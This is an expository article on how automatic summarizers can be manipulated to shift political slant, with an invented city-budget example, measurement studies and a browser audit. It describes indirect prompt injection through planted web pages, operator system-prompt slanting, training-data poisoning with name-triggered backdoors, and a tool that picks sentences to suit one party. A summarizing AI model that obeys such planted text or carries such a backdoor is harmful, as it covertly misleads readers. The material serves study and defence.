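# Adversarial Manipulation of Automatic Summarizers to Shift the Political Slant of Their Output

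## How a summary can take a political side

An automatic summarizer is a program that turns one or more texts into a shorter one. The simplest systems copy a few sentences from the source. The large language models behind many news digests, search answers and chat assistants write the summary in new words. Both leave out most of the source, and someone who controls part of the process can use those omissions to help a political side. They might choose which sentences to keep, write the model's instructions, plant a web page for the model to read, or tamper with its training data.

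Political slant is the degree to which a text favours one party, camp or ideology through selection, wording or framing. Framing means presenting the same facts so that one interpretation stands out. A slanted summary can be fluent, on topic and correct in every sentence, so the usual checks for a bad summary tend to miss it.

### Why one article has many acceptable summaries

*Neural Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes extractive summaries, which copy fragments of the source, usually whole sentences, from abstractive summaries, which paraphrase the source in new words. An extractive system can slant a summary politically only by choosing which fragments to copy, while an abstractive system can also rename things and change who does what in a sentence.

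There is no correct choice of content to check a summary against. Kryściński and colleagues had people summarize 100 news articles and highlight the sentences they had drawn on, with up to five votes for each sentence. On average, 5.4 of an article's roughly 17 sentences were highlighted by at least one person, but only 0.6 got three or more votes. About three sentences in the whole set got all five. When the instructions named three questions that the summary had to answer, the average number of sentences with at least three votes rose to 1.4 per article. So even people with no agenda choose different content, and they differ more when nobody tells them what the summary is for.

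Political news is probably harder than most news to summarize without distortion. The annotators who wrote summaries of Norwegian news articles for *Benchmarking Abstractive Summarisation* (2025) reported that they had to make more choices when summarizing subjective articles, which raised the risk of misrepresenting the text. They struggled most with long opinion pieces, where it was hard to avoid presenting opinions as facts.

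*Spinning Language Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) presents an attack that exploits the range of valid summaries a text can have. An attacker can steer a summarizer towards those that suit him without making it wrong. If he instead attacks a program that labels texts as positive or negative, flipping a label produces a plain error, because each text has only one correct label.

### Three summaries of one budget vote

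Here is an invented news item:

> The Marlow city council voted 5–4 on Tuesday to adopt next year's budget. All five Democrats voted for it and all four Republicans voted against it. The budget raises property tax by 3 percent, about $60 for the average home. It adds $4 million for schools, which will keep open two school libraries that were due to close, and cuts $2 million from road repair. Earlier in the evening the Democrats voted down a Republican plan to keep property tax unchanged by leaving 30 city jobs vacant. Mayor Ana Ruiz, a Democrat, called the budget "an investment in our children." Tom Hale, a Republican councillor, called it "a bill that families can't pay."

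And here are three summaries of it, each 24 words long:

- Neutral: The council adopted a budget that raises property tax by 3 percent, adds $4 million for schools and cuts $2 million from road repair.
- Left-leaning: Democrats on the council voted for a budget that saves two school libraries and gives schools $4 million more, for about $60 a home.
- Right-leaning: Democrats on the council forced through a 3 percent property tax hike, 5–4, and voted down a Republican plan for a budget without one.

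All three are accurate. "Forced through" is a strong name for winning a vote by one, but the Democrats did win it by one.

Most of the slant comes from which facts each summary includes. The left-leaning version mentions the libraries but omits the road cut and never uses the word "tax". The right-leaning version omits the schools and includes the Republican alternative. Neutrality in a summary is a matter of degree, since even the neutral version leaves out the libraries, the party split and the rejected plan. A Republican reader could fairly complain about the omission of the rejected plan.

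Word choice can slant a summary separately from the choice of facts. "Saves" and "gives" sound favorable, "forced through" sounds hostile, and "hike" sounds less friendly than "rise." The two kinds of choice overlap, since "$60 a home" and "3 percent" describe the same increase in different units.

Credit and blame also depend heavily on who is the subject of the sentence. In the neutral version "the council" acts, so nobody in particular earns thanks or anger. The left-leaning version presents the Democrats as rescuers, while the right-leaning one presents them as having raised a tax they could have avoided. Wording can also hide the actor altogether. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (Daffara, Padó and Ceron, 2026) lists passive constructions such as "mistakes were made" among the signals of ideological bias. It also points to reports of killings of women, where writing "dead" instead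 of "murdered" obscures who was responsible.

*The Media Bias Taxonomy* (2023) makes similar distinctions. It groups the omission of facts and the slanted choice of facts as "spin bias" and treats bias through word choice separately. In ordinary news, the choice of facts seems to be the more common source of bias. For *In Plain Sight* (2019), annotators marked each biased passage in a set of news articles as either informational (the fact itself tilts the story) or lexical (the wording does). The large majority were informational, and 48.7% of the informational bias was in quotations. An extractive summarizer can therefore slant a summary a good deal even though it cannot introduce a word like "hike", for example by copying Hale's remark and leaving out the mayor's.

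*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) combines all these routes in one test. It counts a summary as framed if it presents the article through an identifiable lens, whether by emphasis, omission, loaded wording or the assignment of responsibility. In one example, the human summary of an article about South African meat reported, citing a study, that shops had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. A machine summary of the same article described the country as "hit by a growing scandal". Both summaries can fit the facts, but only the machine summary includes a judgment.

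### Style, stance and ideology

"Slanted" can mean several things, and the experiments on manipulated summaries do not all measure the same one.

Political style is the vocabulary and tone typical of a political camp. "Illegal aliens" is a common example of conservative vocabulary in American politics, and a program can pick up such phrases by counting words. Stance is a position towards a particular target, such as a politician, a party or a bill. Burnham (2023), in *Stance Detection*, defines it as how someone would answer a proposition, for example whether they would say yes or no to the council adopting a budget. Ideology is broader. Daffara and colleagues describe it as a stable system of ideas that a group shares and that holds across topics, so one can place a text on the left or right without naming a particular target.

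Sentiment, meaning positive or negative feeling, also differs from stance, though researchers have often used it as a stand-in. Burnham gives the counterexample "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which has positive sentiment but expresses a negative stance toward Trump.

These measures can give opposite results for the same text. "The tax hike will finally pay for the libraries" uses conservative vocabulary but supports the Democrats' budget. A glowing summary about a Republican who broke ranks to fund the schools shows positive sentiment towards a Republican but a left-leaning position on spending. So an experiment that makes a summarizer produce favorable summaries of a named politician shows control over sentiment, and perhaps stance. A separate test is needed to show whether the same method could move summaries to the left or right across many topics.

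### Who could slant a summary, and what each can touch

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attackers of generative AI by what they control: the training data, the model itself, the documents given to the model when it runs, or only the queries they send. For political news, it is more useful to start with the people who might attack a summarizer and identify what each can access.

| Who | What he can change | What is normally out of his reach |
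|---|---|---|
| Publisher of an article | The headline, order, quotations and wording of his own article | The summarizer, its instructions, other outlets' articles |
| Author of a planted page | A page that the summarizer may fetch, including text that human visitors never notice | Whether the system fetches the page, and what else it reads |
| Operator of the digest | The prompt, the list of sources, the choice of model | The internals of a model that he rents from another company |
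| Supplier of a model or dataset | Training examples or the model's parameters | The articles and prompts that customers use later |
| Someone who posts slanted summaries himself | The finished text and where it appears | Other people's summarizers |

The publisher has the most ordinary access of the five, and much of what he might do is hard to tell from normal editing. Someone who plants a web page can go further because of a weakness that NIST describes. A language model receives its instructions and the text it reads through the same channel, so text in a web page can work as a command. A hidden instruction, also called indirect prompt injection, is text planted in a page or link that a model follows as if the user had written it. It can work wherever a service uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering a question by fetching documents and having a model summarize them.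 A planted page can also contain no commands and just supply one side's material.

The operator can slant a summarizer's output without tricking the model, because he writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that usually precede everything else the model reads. NIST treats the system prompt mainly as something outsiders try to override or steal, which makes the operator the victim. But he may be the person readers of a political digest should worry about, since one line added to the prompt would affect every summary and no reader would see it.

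A supplier can slant a summarizer during training through data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. Poisoning can leave a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger such as a politician's name. The attacker may also be someone other than the supplier. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and NIST warns that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Further training by the customer may not remove a backdoor, because researchers have found some that survive it.

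In what Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call a platform attack, the attacker runs his own slanted summarizer on news articles and posts the output on social media. They contrast this with a supply-chain attack, in which he corrupts a model or data that other people will use. The platform attacker has complete control over the text and does not have to break into anything, but he has to find his own audience, whereas the victim's service in a supply-chain attack already has one.

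A summary can also lean when none of these people has intervened. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal shares of left, centre and right articles, and many of the summaries still leaned. Summarizers can also reduce bias, as *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found. Manipulation is intentional, but intent does not show in the text. A reader of the right-leaning summary of the Marlow vote cannot tell whether an operator asked for that slant or the model produced it unprompted. An experimenter can better separate manipulation from unintended bias by running the same summarizer on the same articles with and without the intervention and attributing only the difference to the attacker. Outside the laboratory, some cases fall in between, such as an editor who tunes a digest to his readers' taste and sincerely thinks it balanced.

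### Why a slanted summary can score well on ROUGE

ROUGE is the default automatic score for summaries. It measures the word overlap between a machine summary and a human-written reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order.

Suppose an editor in Marlow wrote this reference, which has 20 words if "5–4" and "$4" count as one word each:

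> The council voted 5–4 for a budget with a 3 percent property tax rise and $4 million more for schools.

The right-leaning summary shares 13 words with it: *the, council, a, 3, percent, property, tax, 5–4, and, voted, a, for, budget*. (A repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in the reference, so the summary's third "a" earns nothing.) Recall is the shared words divided by the length of the reference, 13/20 = 0.65. Precision is the shared words divided by the length of the summary, 13/24 = 0.54. The usual score, F1, combines the two:

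F1 = 2 × 13 / (24 + 20) = 0.59

The same count for the other two summaries, and for word pairs, gives:

| Summary | Shared words | ROUGE-1 F1 | Shared pairs | ROUGE-2 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 13 | 0.59 | 6 | 0.29 |
| Left-leaning | 13 | 0.59 | 7 | 0.33 |
| Right-leaning | 13 | 0.59 | 7 | 0.33 |

The exact tie is specific to this example, and a different reference would change the order. But nothing in the formula reliably ranks the neutral version first. Replacing "rise" with "hike" loses one match, as would any neutral synonym. Leaving out the schools loses a few matches, which other shared words can make up. *ROUGE-K* (2024) points out that the score treats every match as equally important, so a summary that lacks a key word can beat one that has it. In the paper's example, BERTScore, a newer measure based on a language model, also scored the summary without the key word higher.

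ROUGE is a weak guide even to ordinary summary quality. Kryściński and colleagues had five judges rate each summary that 13 systems produced for 100 articles. ROUGE-1 had a correlation of only 0.07 with the judges' ratings of relevance (the selection of important content). ROUGE-1 was better at ranking the systems, with a rank correlation of 0.29 overall and 0.45 for extractive systems. Those systems date from 2019 or earlier, but ROUGE still works the same way, and *Can Classical Semantic-Extractive Summarization Be Evaluated in Hindi?* (2026) also advises against relying on it alone because it credits shared words, not shared meaning. When a study of an attack reports that ROUGE barely changed, the summaries still resemble the reference in wording, but their political side may have changed.

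## How slant is measured, and how much summarizers add without an attacker

Recognising manipulation requires knowing how much slant the same kind of system produces without an attacker, and therefore a way to measure slant. Researchers have several methods, all of them incomplete.

### Human readers and word lists

The most direct way to measure slant is to ask people to judge it, but their own politics affect their answers. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2022), in *NeuS*, tried to avoid this by recruiting only people from outside the United States who considered themselves unbiased towards its parties to compare summaries of American news. But such readers may miss a phrase that an American would recognise as partisan. Human labelling is also slow, so it usually covers a few dozen or a few hundred texts and is mainly used to check an automatic measure.

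The automatic measure scores a summary by its emotional words. Lee and colleagues started from neutral summaries written by experts at AllSides, a website that shows left, centre and right reports of the same event side by side. They ignored every word that a machine summary shared with the expert one, so "riot" did not count against the machine summary if the expert had also used it. From the remaining words, they kept those that a dictionary rates as clearly positive or negative and added up how stirring each one is. When annotators picked the more biased of two summaries, their choice also had the higher score 80% of the time.

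This kind of word count measures how heated a summary's language is, but not its political direction. It also cannot detect omissions. It would probably rate the left-leaning summary of the Marlow budget vote as fairly calm.

### Classifiers and partisan comparison texts

A trained classifier does give the direction of slant. It learns from labelled examples to sort texts into left, centre and right. *When Bigger Isn't Better* applies one to summaries by 13 open models and reports that the summaries under-represented centrist material and over-represented partisan material. The labels are coarse, though, because each source article in that study carries its publisher's rating. Even a routine budget report counts as right-leaning if it appears in a right-leaning newspaper.

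Classifiers may also misread short texts. *P^3SUM* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) compared articles with summaries by six systems, the newest of which was the ChatGPT of the time, and found that the political label changed in more than half of the cases. But the label also changed in 57% to 61% of the human-written reference summaries. In a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, 52% of the human summaries were labeled further right than the article and 9% further left. Liu and colleagues conclude that human summaries also distort the author's stance. It seems at least as likely that the classifier labels one sentence differently from a whole article.

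Another approach is to ask which partisan version a default summary resembles more. Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024), in *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral*, had four models summarize 20,344 articles on divisive topics three times: with no political instruction, from a pro-Democratic angle and from a pro-Republican one. They then trained one classifier to tell the default summaries from the Democratic ones and another to tell them from the Republican ones. If a classifier does little better than 50%, the two sets are nearly indistinguishable. Their index is a simple difference:

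P = accuracy (Democratic vs default) − accuracy (Republican vs default)

A negative P means that the default summaries are closer to the Democratic ones. The largest gaps were −9.49 percentage points for gun control and −6.14 for healthcare. The models were older, and three were small. The method also has a weakness at any model size, because it relies on each model's own version of a Republican summary. If that version is a caricature, the classifier will identify it easily, and the default will look Democratic by comparison. Vijay and colleagues' index also compares summaries only with one another, not with the articles, so faithful summaries of left-leaning articles could produce the same result.

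Real news coverage is a better reference for measuring slant. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) asked models for neutral summaries of 1,018 reports from centrist outlets and measured how similar each summary was to a left-leaning and a right-leaning outlet's article on the same event. The models differed significantly. However, a summary can also resemble those articles more because it covers the event better or sounds more like a newspaper.

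### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output. It can apply a written definition and take context into account, and it is cheap enough to run on tens of thousands of texts. Researchers also use judges to score summaries written under openly partisan instructions, where the slant is presumably easier to spot.

Judges usually rate one text at a time, so they cannot tell what a summary left out. A judge would probably flag "forced through" in the right-leaning Marlow summary, but might well accept "Democrats on the council raised property tax by 3 percent and voted down a Republican plan to avoid it", which is just as selective. A judge may also share the political leanings of the summarizer it grades, and would then rate their shared slant as neutral.

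Some researchers correct for a judge's errors. Pastorino and Moosavi had three OpenAI models vote on whether each summary was framed, and an expert labelled 320 of the same summaries. The expert agreed with 77.8% of the "framed" verdicts, and also found framing in 16.3% of the summaries that the jury had cleared. If the jury flags a share p of a system's summaries, the corrected framing rate is

0.778p + 0.163(1 − p)

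So a system whose summaries the jury never flags still gets a rate of 16.3%, and no system can exceed 77.8%. The rates are more useful for comparing systems than as literal percentages. All 320 summaries were machine-written, so the correction may be less accurate for human-written ones.

### Swapping one politician's name for another

It is hard to separate the slant a summarizer adds from the slant already in the article. Zhou and Tan (2023), in *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, changed only the politician's name in each article, so that any consistent difference between the summaries of the two versions must come from the name. They took 157,648 news articles from 2020 and 2021 that mentioned Donald Trump but not Joe Biden, replaced Trump's name with Biden's, and ran both versions through the same summarizer. They did the reverse with 85,952 articles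 that mentioned only Biden, and repeated the process with Barack Obama and George W. Bush as replacements.

The study covered four summarizers from before the chatbot era, one extractive and three abstractive. The abstractive ones generally named Trump less often than they named another president in the same article. They also tended to use the word "administration" less with him, which makes his actions look more like one man's. Most of the systems associated Biden with the title of vice president, even in articles from 2021, when he was president. Differences were largest when the article centred on the politician. The extractive system's summaries changed least, since it could only pick different sentences.

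None of these differences is inherently left-wing or right-wing. Fewer mentions benefit a politician if the article is about a scandal, for example. Zhou and Tan explicitly do not endorse reading the summaries as anti-Trump. Swapping names can also produce nonsense, such as Biden standing trial in Trump's impeachment, and the summarizer may respond to that oddity. The method tests how individuals are treated, so it misses slant about policies with no famous name attached.

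Zhou and Tan point out that the test could also be used as an attack. Someone could replace Trump's name with Biden's in an article, summarize it, and then change the name back in the summary.

### What three browsers did to 13,777 articles

The best figures for how summarizers normally behave come from a 2026 audit by Yan Xia and colleagues, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*. They tested the summary features built into Google Chrome (which runs on Gemini), Microsoft Edge (Copilot) and Perplexity's browser, Comet. They sampled 1,000 political articles published between January 2024 and June 2025 from each of 15 US outlets (five left-leaning, five centrist and five right-leaning). In February and March 2026, a script opened each article in each browser and requested the default summary in a fresh conversation. After discarding failures,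 they had valid summaries from all three browsers for 13,777 articles, or 41,331 summaries in total.

They had planned to include Breitbart and ZeroHedge, but the browsers consistently refused to summarize those sites, so the results may not hold for outlets that far to the right.

The summaries were mostly accurate. The source article fully supported 82.8% of their sentences and contradicted 2.5%, and the rest could not be checked against it. In a sample that an annotator read closely, the most common error was attributing a statement to the wrong person, and only about 5% of the inaccurate sentences were entirely made up.

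To measure slant, Xia and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate every article and every summary on a five-point scale from far left to far right. It rated 5,396 articles as slanted and 8,381 as neutral. On average, about 31% of the slanted articles got a less slanted summary (28.3% of the left-leaning ones and 33.3% of the right-leaning ones). Of the neutral articles, 94.7% got a neutral summary, so about 5.3% got a slanted one. The paper's headline figure is 2.6%, apparently because it averages the shifts to the left and to the right instead of adding them. In a typical browser, about 1,650 slanted articles got a less slanted summary, and about 440 neutral articles got a slanted one.

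The averages hide a large difference between products. Edge toned down 53% of right-leaning articles and only 34% of left-leaning ones. Chrome toned down 28% and 30%, and Comet 19% and 21%. The overall mix of ratings makes the effect clearer:

| | Left-leaning | Neutral | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original articles | 21.2% | 60.8% | 18.0% |
| Edge summaries | 15.8% | 74.8% | 9.4% |
| Chrome summaries | 16.7% | 67.9% | 15.5% |
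| Comet summaries | 19.4% | 62.7% | 17.9% |

The original articles included about 1.2 left-leaning articles for every right-leaning one. The ratio was 1.7 in Edge's summaries and 1.1 in Chrome's and Comet's. Someone who read all the articles through Edge would see less slant overall, but a larger share of the slanted summaries would lean left. The right-leaning share hardly changed in Comet's summaries because some neutral articles gained a right-leaning slant while some right-leaning articles lost theirs.

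### Where the asymmetries come from

Xia and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 rate each text as positive, neutral or negative towards each party. The browsers neutralized articles about Democrats at similar rates, 34.9% of favourable ones and 33.3% of hostile ones. They neutralized 41.2% of articles favourable to Republicans but only 22.6% of hostile ones, and all three browsers showed this gap.

To find out why, the researchers read 20 of the articles and their 60 summaries. Praise tended to consist of positive framing, selective emphasis and one-sided quotation, which a summary easily loses. Criticism was more often the substance of the article, so it stayed in the summaries. Articles hostile to Republicans also tended to focus only on that criticism, while criticism of Democrats was often a side theme in an article praising Republicans, and summarizers drop side themes first. In the full set,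 27% of the anti-Democratic articles were also pro-Republican, compared with 14% of the anti-Republican articles that were also pro-Democratic.

This explains part of the gap without any bias in the summarizer, though it rests on only 20 articles. It does not explain why Edge toned down right-leaning articles more than left-leaning ones. All three browsers summarized the same articles, so if a feature of the articles were the cause, Chrome and Comet should have done the same, and neither did.

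Xia and colleagues also found a difference in how Edge introduced its summaries. It typically announced a "clear, concise summary", but sometimes wrote "neutral" instead of "concise". It did so in 6.6% of its summaries of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of those of pro-Democratic ones. The researchers conclude that Edge may be biased towards toning down pro-Republican content. The cause might be the model, Microsoft's instructions to it or some safety policy, and the audit cannot show which.

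When the summary of a neutral article had a slant, it usually matched the publisher's. About 9% of neutral articles from right-leaning outlets got right-leaning summaries, and 1% got left-leaning ones. For neutral articles from left-leaning outlets, 6% got left-leaning summaries and almost none got right-leaning ones. The browsers may have been influenced by the publisher's name on the page, or the articles may have had a faint slant that the judge missed.

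The shift also varied by topic. Summaries of neutral articles about gender and diversity programmes moved left in 14% of cases and right in 3%, while the figures for immigration were 10% and 2%. Summaries of articles about guns, religion and the economy were among those that shifted furthest right. A single baseline for political news would therefore be misleading.

### How far to trust the ratings

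Two people rated a sample of 25 articles and their 75 summaries. GPT-5.2 gave the same ideology rating as one of them in 80% of cases, about as often as the two people agreed with each other (79%). Its F1 score averaged over the five ratings, a stricter measure, was only .47. This average weights rare ratings such as "far left" as heavily as "neutral", so a few mistakes on rare ratings lower it a lot. A score that gives partial credit for near misses was .90, which means most disagreements were between neighbouring points on the scale.

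However, a one-point error matters, because the single point between "right" and "neutral" determines whether a summary counts as toned down.

The judge's random errors also inflate the counts in both directions. If the judge wrongly rates a neutral article as slanted but rates its summary correctly, the pair counts as a reduction in bias. The overall shares in the table are less distorted because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, provided the judge is about equally reliable on articles and summaries. Edge raised the share of neutral texts by 14 percentage points and Comet by only two, so the evidence that summarizers reduce slant is strong for Edge and fairly weak for Comet.

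### Why two other studies look less favourable

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) measured framing as sentiment. They used GPT-4o-mini to label each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and counted every mismatch as a change in framing. They report that GPT-3.5 and three small open models changed the framing in 14.5% to 34.5% of summaries of Amazon electronics reviews, and in 21.9% to 26.2% of summaries of 1,000 CNN and NPR interviews. All four models are much less capable than the systems in current browsers.

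Much of the contrast with the browser audit comes from how changes are counted. For all four models, more than half of the changes in the news interviews were towards neutral. Alessa and colleagues count these as faults, while Xia and colleagues count such changes as improvements. The audit's results on negativity allow a rough comparison. The browsers removed the negativity from 34.8% of 6,759 negative articles and added it to 8.8% of 7,018 others. Together, these changes affected about 22% of all summaries, in line with the older models' results on interviews.

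Pastorino and Moosavi tested 27 systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and early versions of Claude, on BBC articles. Many of the larger models framed their summaries more often than the people who wrote the reference summaries did. In political news the human rate was about 53%, and nearly all the large models exceeded it. In health and science the human rate was 31%, and many of the large models exceeded that too. Models with extra training on the BBC summaries framed less.

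Several features of this test raise the numbers. Each summary was a single sentence, whereas the browser summaries ran to about ten, and a writer with one sentence can hardly avoid choosing an angle. The label also covers any identifiable angle, political or not, so a sentence that stresses a shopkeeper's losses counts as much as one that blames a party. Finally, the test compares the model's summary with a human summary rather than with the article, so a summary counts as framed even if the model faithfully reproduced the article's own framing. The benchmark is evidence that models often frame news more than BBC writers do, but it does not measure how much political slant they add to the articles they summarize.

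### Should a summary keep the article's slant?

These studies also disagree about what a good summary is. Suppose a Republican councillor writes a column calling the budget a raid on family savings. A summary that repeats the charge is faithful to the column but slanted, while one that reports only a 3 percent tax rise avoids the slant but misrepresents what the councillor wrote.

Liu and colleagues argue that a summarizer should be faithful to the author's perspective, and that one that neutralizes everything misinforms readers about the original article. Their system repeatedly checks the political leaning of its draft summary as it writes, and moves the draft back towards the article's leaning. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025) applies similar reasoning to moral language. It presents a method for keeping a journalist's morally charged words in the summary, because these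 words convey a judgment.

Lee and colleagues take the opposite view and want as little framing as possible. But they summarize three reports of each event, from the left, the centre and the right, so there is no single author to be faithful to. The two positions conflict only when the source is a single partisan article, as it often is when someone uses a browser's summary button.

A good argument against simply removing the slant in that case is that loaded language warns readers they are reading one side's account. A summary that drops the loaded language but keeps the one-sided choice of facts will seem more trustworthy than the article did. Xia and colleagues make the related point that emphasis and tone make journalists' own biases more transparent.

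A summarizer can avoid much of the conflict by attributing opinions to their source. "Hale argues that the budget is a raid on family savings" keeps the opinion without endorsing it. In the browser audit, GPT-5.2 had instructions to disregard views that a text only quotes or describes, so it should rate such a sentence as neutral. Among slanted articles, 31% had summaries that were rated less slanted, but some of those summaries may have reported the slant faithfully.

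"Neutral" can mean even more things when a summary draws on several sources. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, one measure favors equal space for each side, another favors keeping the proportions of the sources, and a third favors a neutral tone whatever the mix. If three articles defend the Marlow budget and one attacks it, the critics would get half of the summary under the first measure and a quarter under the second. No family of models did well on all of the study's measures, and an operator who wants a particular result can choose the definition that produces it.

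He can also switch between definitions. If he neutralizes right-leaning articles and summarizes left-leaning ones faithfully, he can defend each summary under one definition or the other. Someone would have to compare how the digest treats the two sides to see the slant. Even then, a difference in rates doesn't prove that the digest applies different rules to the two sides, because the articles themselves may differ. In the browser audit, 8% of the right-leaning articles were far right, compared with 0.5% of the left-leaning ones that were far left.

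## Selecting sentences that suit one side

Someone can slant a summary of an article by copying only the sentences that suit one side. *"TL;DR:" Out-of-Context Adversarial Text Summarization and Hashtag Recommendation* (Jachim, Sharevski and Pieroni, 2021) presents a tool that does this automatically. The tool, called the Out-of-Context Summarizer, takes any public news article and produces a summary that fits either a liberal or a conservative agenda.

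This is a platform attack, since the user runs the tool himself and posts the result. The tool also suggests hashtags that make the summary more polarizing, in case he wants to troll on Twitter or Parler. The hashtags do not have to come from the article, so they can add hostility that the copied sentences lack.

### How the tool scores a sentence

The tool combines an old method of finding an article's main sentences with a classifier that estimates which outlet a sentence came from. Jachim and colleagues trained the classifier on sentences from Vox, their liberal example, and Breitbart, their conservative one.

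They first turned each sentence into numbers using TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). This method gives a word more weight if it occurs often in the text at hand, and less if it occurs in many other texts. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, gives a common version of the formula:

weight = (1 + ln tf) × (ln((1 + N) / (1 + df)) + 1)

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the text, N is the number of training texts, and df is the number of those texts containing the word. With 9,999 training sentences, a word that occurs once in a sentence gets a weight of 7.9 if it appears in only nine of them and 1.7 if it appears in half. Few sentences repeat a word, so a word's weight depends mostly on how rare it is. TF-IDF mostly ignores word order, so "Democrats blame Republicans" and "Republicans blame Democrats" get the same weights if each word is counted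 separately.

Jachim and colleagues then balanced the two classes so that the classifier could not do well just by favouring the outlet with more sentences. The classifier is a random forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree learns from a different random sample of the training data and classifies a sentence using a series of simple tests, such as whether a given word's weight exceeds some value. The trees' combined answers give a probability p that the sentence comes from the chosen outlet.

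The other half of the score measures how central a sentence is to the article. The program counts how often each word occurs in the article and adds up these counts for the words in the sentence. A sentence full of the article's recurring words gets a high sum. The complete score is

score = p^x × (sum of word frequencies) × (length weight)

The length weight keeps the score from favouring long sentences, since a sum grows with every added word. The exponent x sets how much the political side matters. At x = 0, p^x is always 1, so the tool is an ordinary frequency-based summarizer. As x grows, sentences that are unlikely to come from the chosen outlet lose more of their score.

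Suppose an article has two sentences of equal length, so the length weight makes no difference. Sentence A is more central, with a frequency sum of 40, but the classifier gives it a p of 0.5. Sentence B has a frequency sum of 25 and a p of 0.7.

| x | Score of A | Score of B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 25 | A |
| 1 | 40 × 0.5 = 20 | 25 × 0.7 = 17.5 | A |
| 2 | 40 × 0.25 = 10 | 25 × 0.49 = 12.25 | B |

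B outscores A when (0.7/0.5)^x exceeds 40/25, which happens when x is above about 1.4. A summary that favours the other outlet uses the probability 1 − p instead, which is 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B. At x = 2, A then scores 10 and B scores 2.25. The same article and exponent therefore put B in one side's summary and A in the other's.

Many sentences in a plain news report probably don't sound much like either outlet, so their values of p will be close together. If B had a p of 0.52 instead of 0.7, x would have to reach about 12 before B overtook A. At that setting, a sentence with a p of 0.6 gets about nine times the score of an equally central one with a p of 0.5. The tool would then choose sentences mostly by small differences in p, many of which may be noise. So it should work best on articles that contain strongly worded material from both sides.

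### What copied sentences can do to a story

Jachim and colleagues print pairs of summaries, including a liberal and a conservative summary of one article about election funding. Both consist of sentences from that article.

The invented Marlow budget story shows how much this can achieve. Here are two summaries that someone could make by copying three sentences each:

- Left-leaning: The Marlow city council voted 5–4 on Tuesday to adopt next year's budget. It adds $4 million for schools, which will keep open two school libraries that were due to close, and cuts $2 million from road repair. Mayor Ana Ruiz, a Democrat, called the budget "an investment in our children."
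- Right-leaning: The Marlow city council voted 5–4 on Tuesday to adopt next year's budget. The budget raises property tax by 3 percent, about $60 for the average home. Tom Hale, a Republican councillor, called it "a bill that families can't pay."

The first sentence is the same in both versions, so the slant comes from the other two. The quotations matter most because they bring in opinions that a news reporter would not state as his own. But copying whole sentences also limits the attacker. The left-leaning version has to mention the road cut because it is in the same sentence as the libraries. A person or a language model writing freely would leave it out.

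A copied sentence can also mislead readers when the summary omits the sentences around it. If the attacker adds the sentence about the Democrats voting down the Republican tax plan, which comes before Hale's remark in the article, to the summary, then "it" in "called it 'a bill that families can't pay'" seems to refer to the Republican plan. Hale then appears to be attacking his own party.

Such accidents are common even when nobody is trying to slant the summary. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) had people check 1,600 summaries that 16 extractive systems produced from 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles. They found at least one of five kinds of problem in 30.3% of the summaries. In 15.4%, a word such as "he" or "that" had no clear referent, and in 3.9%, such a word pointed to the wrong thing. In 10.7%, a sentence depended on missing context, for example by opening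 with "But" when the summary left out the statement it qualified.

The system that copied an article's first three sentences had the fewest problems. Systems that picked sentences from the middle were more likely to separate a pronoun from its noun. An attacker who selects sentences by political side doesn't keep to the opening ones, so his summaries may read worse than ordinary ones. But a false connection between sentences can also help him. One summary of an article about Mount Everest put fragments about climbers who had died next to fragments about a clean-up expedition, which suggested that 200 people had died collecting rubbish.

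### What 93% precision measures

Jachim and colleagues report that their classifier reached 93% precision and 93% recall on political articles. For Breitbart, precision is the share of sentences attributed to the outlet that came from it, and recall is the share of all Breitbart sentences that the classifier found. The researchers tested the classifier on Vox and Breitbart sentences they had held back from training, so the figures show that it can tell these two outlets apart. They do not show whether it can find the conservative sentences in an article from a third outlet, or whether readers would find the resulting summary conservative.

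On COVID-19 articles, the classifier had 79% precision and 99% recall. For Breitbart sentences alone, precision was only 58%. The other 42% of the sentences it attributed to Breitbart came from Vox, so a "conservative" label on a sentence about the pandemic was not much more reliable than a coin toss in this test. The classifier may still have misjudged very few Vox sentences, if few of the test sentences were from Breitbart. For example, in a test with 2,000 Vox sentences and 29 Breitbart ones, a classifier that found all 29 and mistook 21 Vox sentences for Breitbart's would misjudge only about 1% of the Vox sentences, but its precision for Breitbart would be 29/50, or 58%.

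A bigger worry is that the classifier may have learned to recognise the outlets rather than their politics. It was trained on only one outlet for each side, so it could use any difference between Vox and Breitbart, including house style, choice of subjects and how each introduces quotations. If Breitbart wrote more about the border, for example, a sentence that mentioned the border would look conservative to the classifier whatever its slant.

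Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020), in *We Can Detect Your Bias*, measured how large this effect can be. They collected 34,737 articles from 73 outlets, with each article rated left, centre or right, and trained BERT, an early language model, to predict the rating. On the same 1,200 test articles from 12 outlets, BERT was right 79.8% of the time when its training set included other articles from those outlets and 36.8% of the time when it did not, which is worse than always giving the most common rating (41.7%). They had already removed the names of authors and outlets from the text. In a separate test, BERT identified which of the 73 outlets had published an article 80% of the time.

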